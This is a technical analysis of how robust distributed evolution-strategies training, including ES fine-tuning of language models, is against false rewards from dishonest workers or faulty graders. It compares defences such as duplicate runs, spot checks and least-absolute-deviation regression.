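A dishonest worker has less power in distributed ES than in ordinary distributed training, where a false gradient can push the parameters in any direction. When the ES update is a basic average with a separate baseline, a false reward can only push it forwards or backwards along the worker's own perturbation.

One defence is to give every perturbation to three workers and take the median of their reported rewards. If 10% of a large pool of workers are dishonest and the assignment is random, about 2.8% of perturbations go to two or more dishonest workers. This defence takes three times as much computation. It works best if the random seed also fixes the simulated environment, so that honest workers report identical rewards.

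When rerunning a rollout gives an identical reward, spot checks take less computation. If the learner reruns a random 1% of the rollouts on a trusted machine, a worker that falsifies 300 results has a 5% chance of escaping detection. However, spot checks identify the culprit only after some damage, and they do not work on physical robots, which never repeat a run exactly.

LAD withstands fixed-support corruption of less than half the measurements. It needs neither duplicate runs nor a trusted machine for the perturbed policies, but it needs many measurements per parameter. Duplicate runs and spot checks also work with very few measurements per parameter, as is normal when ES trains a language model.

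### Evolution strategies for language models

Training by backpropagation has to store many intermediate results. *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the renewed interest in derivative-free methods for large models to the memory this takes. ES only has to run the model and score its answers.

Dailey and colleagues trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to solve Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles, using 30 perturbations per update. They scored each perturbed model on 800 problems and standardised the scores instead of ranking them.

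Sarkar and colleagues used far more perturbations in their system, EGGROLL. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model while generating 8,192 answers at once, each of which could come from a different perturbation. For each question, they subtracted the average score of all the perturbed models from each model's score, then divided by a standard deviation common to all questions and averaged the results. With a much smaller, six-layer model, they used up to 1,048,576 perturbations per update.

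EGGROLL saves computation by perturbing each weight matrix with the product of two thin random matrices, often just a column times a row. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that this adds very little noise. For an m × n matrix, N mirrored pairs and a locally linear reward, the squared error of the estimate is about mn/N times the squared length of the gradient. The simplified perturbations raise this squared error by only 0.098% for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. But even with 4,096 pairs, the error for a matrix of that size is about 64 times as long as the gradient.

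ES still works because random changes to the parameters do these models little harm. In Dailey and colleagues' runs, the part of each update perpendicular to the gradient was about 15,000 times as long as the part along it. Using more than about 30 perturbations still did not increase progress per update.

Kaya and Hashemi also replace the mirrored pairs with single perturbations, and compare each score with the average of the others. At equal running time, this raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 71% to 79%. This change should not make training more sensitive to false scores, because an error of a given size in one score shifts the estimate by almost the same distance in both schemes, for the same number of evaluations and before standardisation.

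### What false scores would do

None of the main experiments in these three papers includes deliberately false rewards. Such tests may exist elsewhere, but the effect of false rewards on these systems has to be estimated by calculation.

Dailey and colleagues give a formula for the effect of random errors in the scores. If the errors are n times as large as the true differences between perturbations, the expected progress per update shrinks by a factor of √(1 + n²). Errors as large as the true differences reduce expected progress by 29%, and errors ten times as large reduce it by 90%.

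As in ES for robots, a single hugely wrong score makes the standardised update mostly noise but does not make it larger. A model that tolerates the usual noise should therefore lose little more than that update's progress. If 1% of scores were this wrong, about 26% of updates would contain at least one.

Deliberate attacks would be more serious. According to the calculation for basic ES, an attacker could cancel the expected progress by mirroring roughly the four most extreme of the 30 scores around the average of all 30.

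A faulty grading program could do similar harm without an attacker. If it accepts wrong answers in a certain format, every perturbation that makes the format more common gets a slightly higher score. The scores then fit a false gradient, as with the small coordinated errors described above, and ranks, clipping and LAD cannot detect it.

### Regression with fewer measurements than parameters

For a model with 7 billion parameters, LAD would need over 7 billion evaluations per update. A million perturbations would provide ten measurements per parameter for a model with only about 100,000 parameters.

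EGGROLL's perturbations would also lower the corruption limit. If the gradient error in one weight matrix is also a column times a row, it changes each measurement in proportion to a product of two Gaussian numbers. Such products have larger extreme values than a single Gaussian, so the half-weight calculation behind ρ* gives a limit of about 15% instead of 23.9%.

Sparse regression would need a gradient with extremely few nonzero entries. Recovering s nonzero entries out of d takes roughly s log(ed/s) measurements, so for a gradient with 7 billion entries, 30 measurements would be enough if one entry were nonzero, and 8,192 would be enough for about 460. These papers give no reason to expect such sparse gradients.

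The alternative is to train fewer parameters. Sarkar and colleagues describe earlier work that added small low-rank matrices to a language model and used ES to train only their singular values, which set the strength of each component. With 16 values in each of 200 matrices, there would be 3,200 unknowns, so 32,000 evaluations would supply ten measurements per unknown. They also mention a method that uses principal component analysis to find a low-dimensional search space. If that method relied on past updates, earlier false rewards could distort the search space.

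LAD could also protect ordinary ES even when the gradient has no special structure. The learner would draw 30 random directions and evaluate 300 random mixtures of them, scaled to the usual perturbation length. If F is close to linear, each score depends on only 30 unknown slopes, one per direction, and LAD can estimate them from ten scores per slope. Weighting each direction by its slope then gives the update that basic ES would have made from 30 true rewards. By Donoho and Tanner's figures for large problems, this scheme would withstand malicious errors in at least 12.6% of the scores, but it would need ten times as many evaluations as basic ES. None of the three papers tests it.

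The regression would also need an intercept. Dailey and colleagues found that, for much of their training runs, all 30 perturbed models scored worse than the unperturbed model, although the updates still improved it. If LAD used the unperturbed score as its baseline instead of fitting an intercept, the baseline would be too high and would distort every slope.
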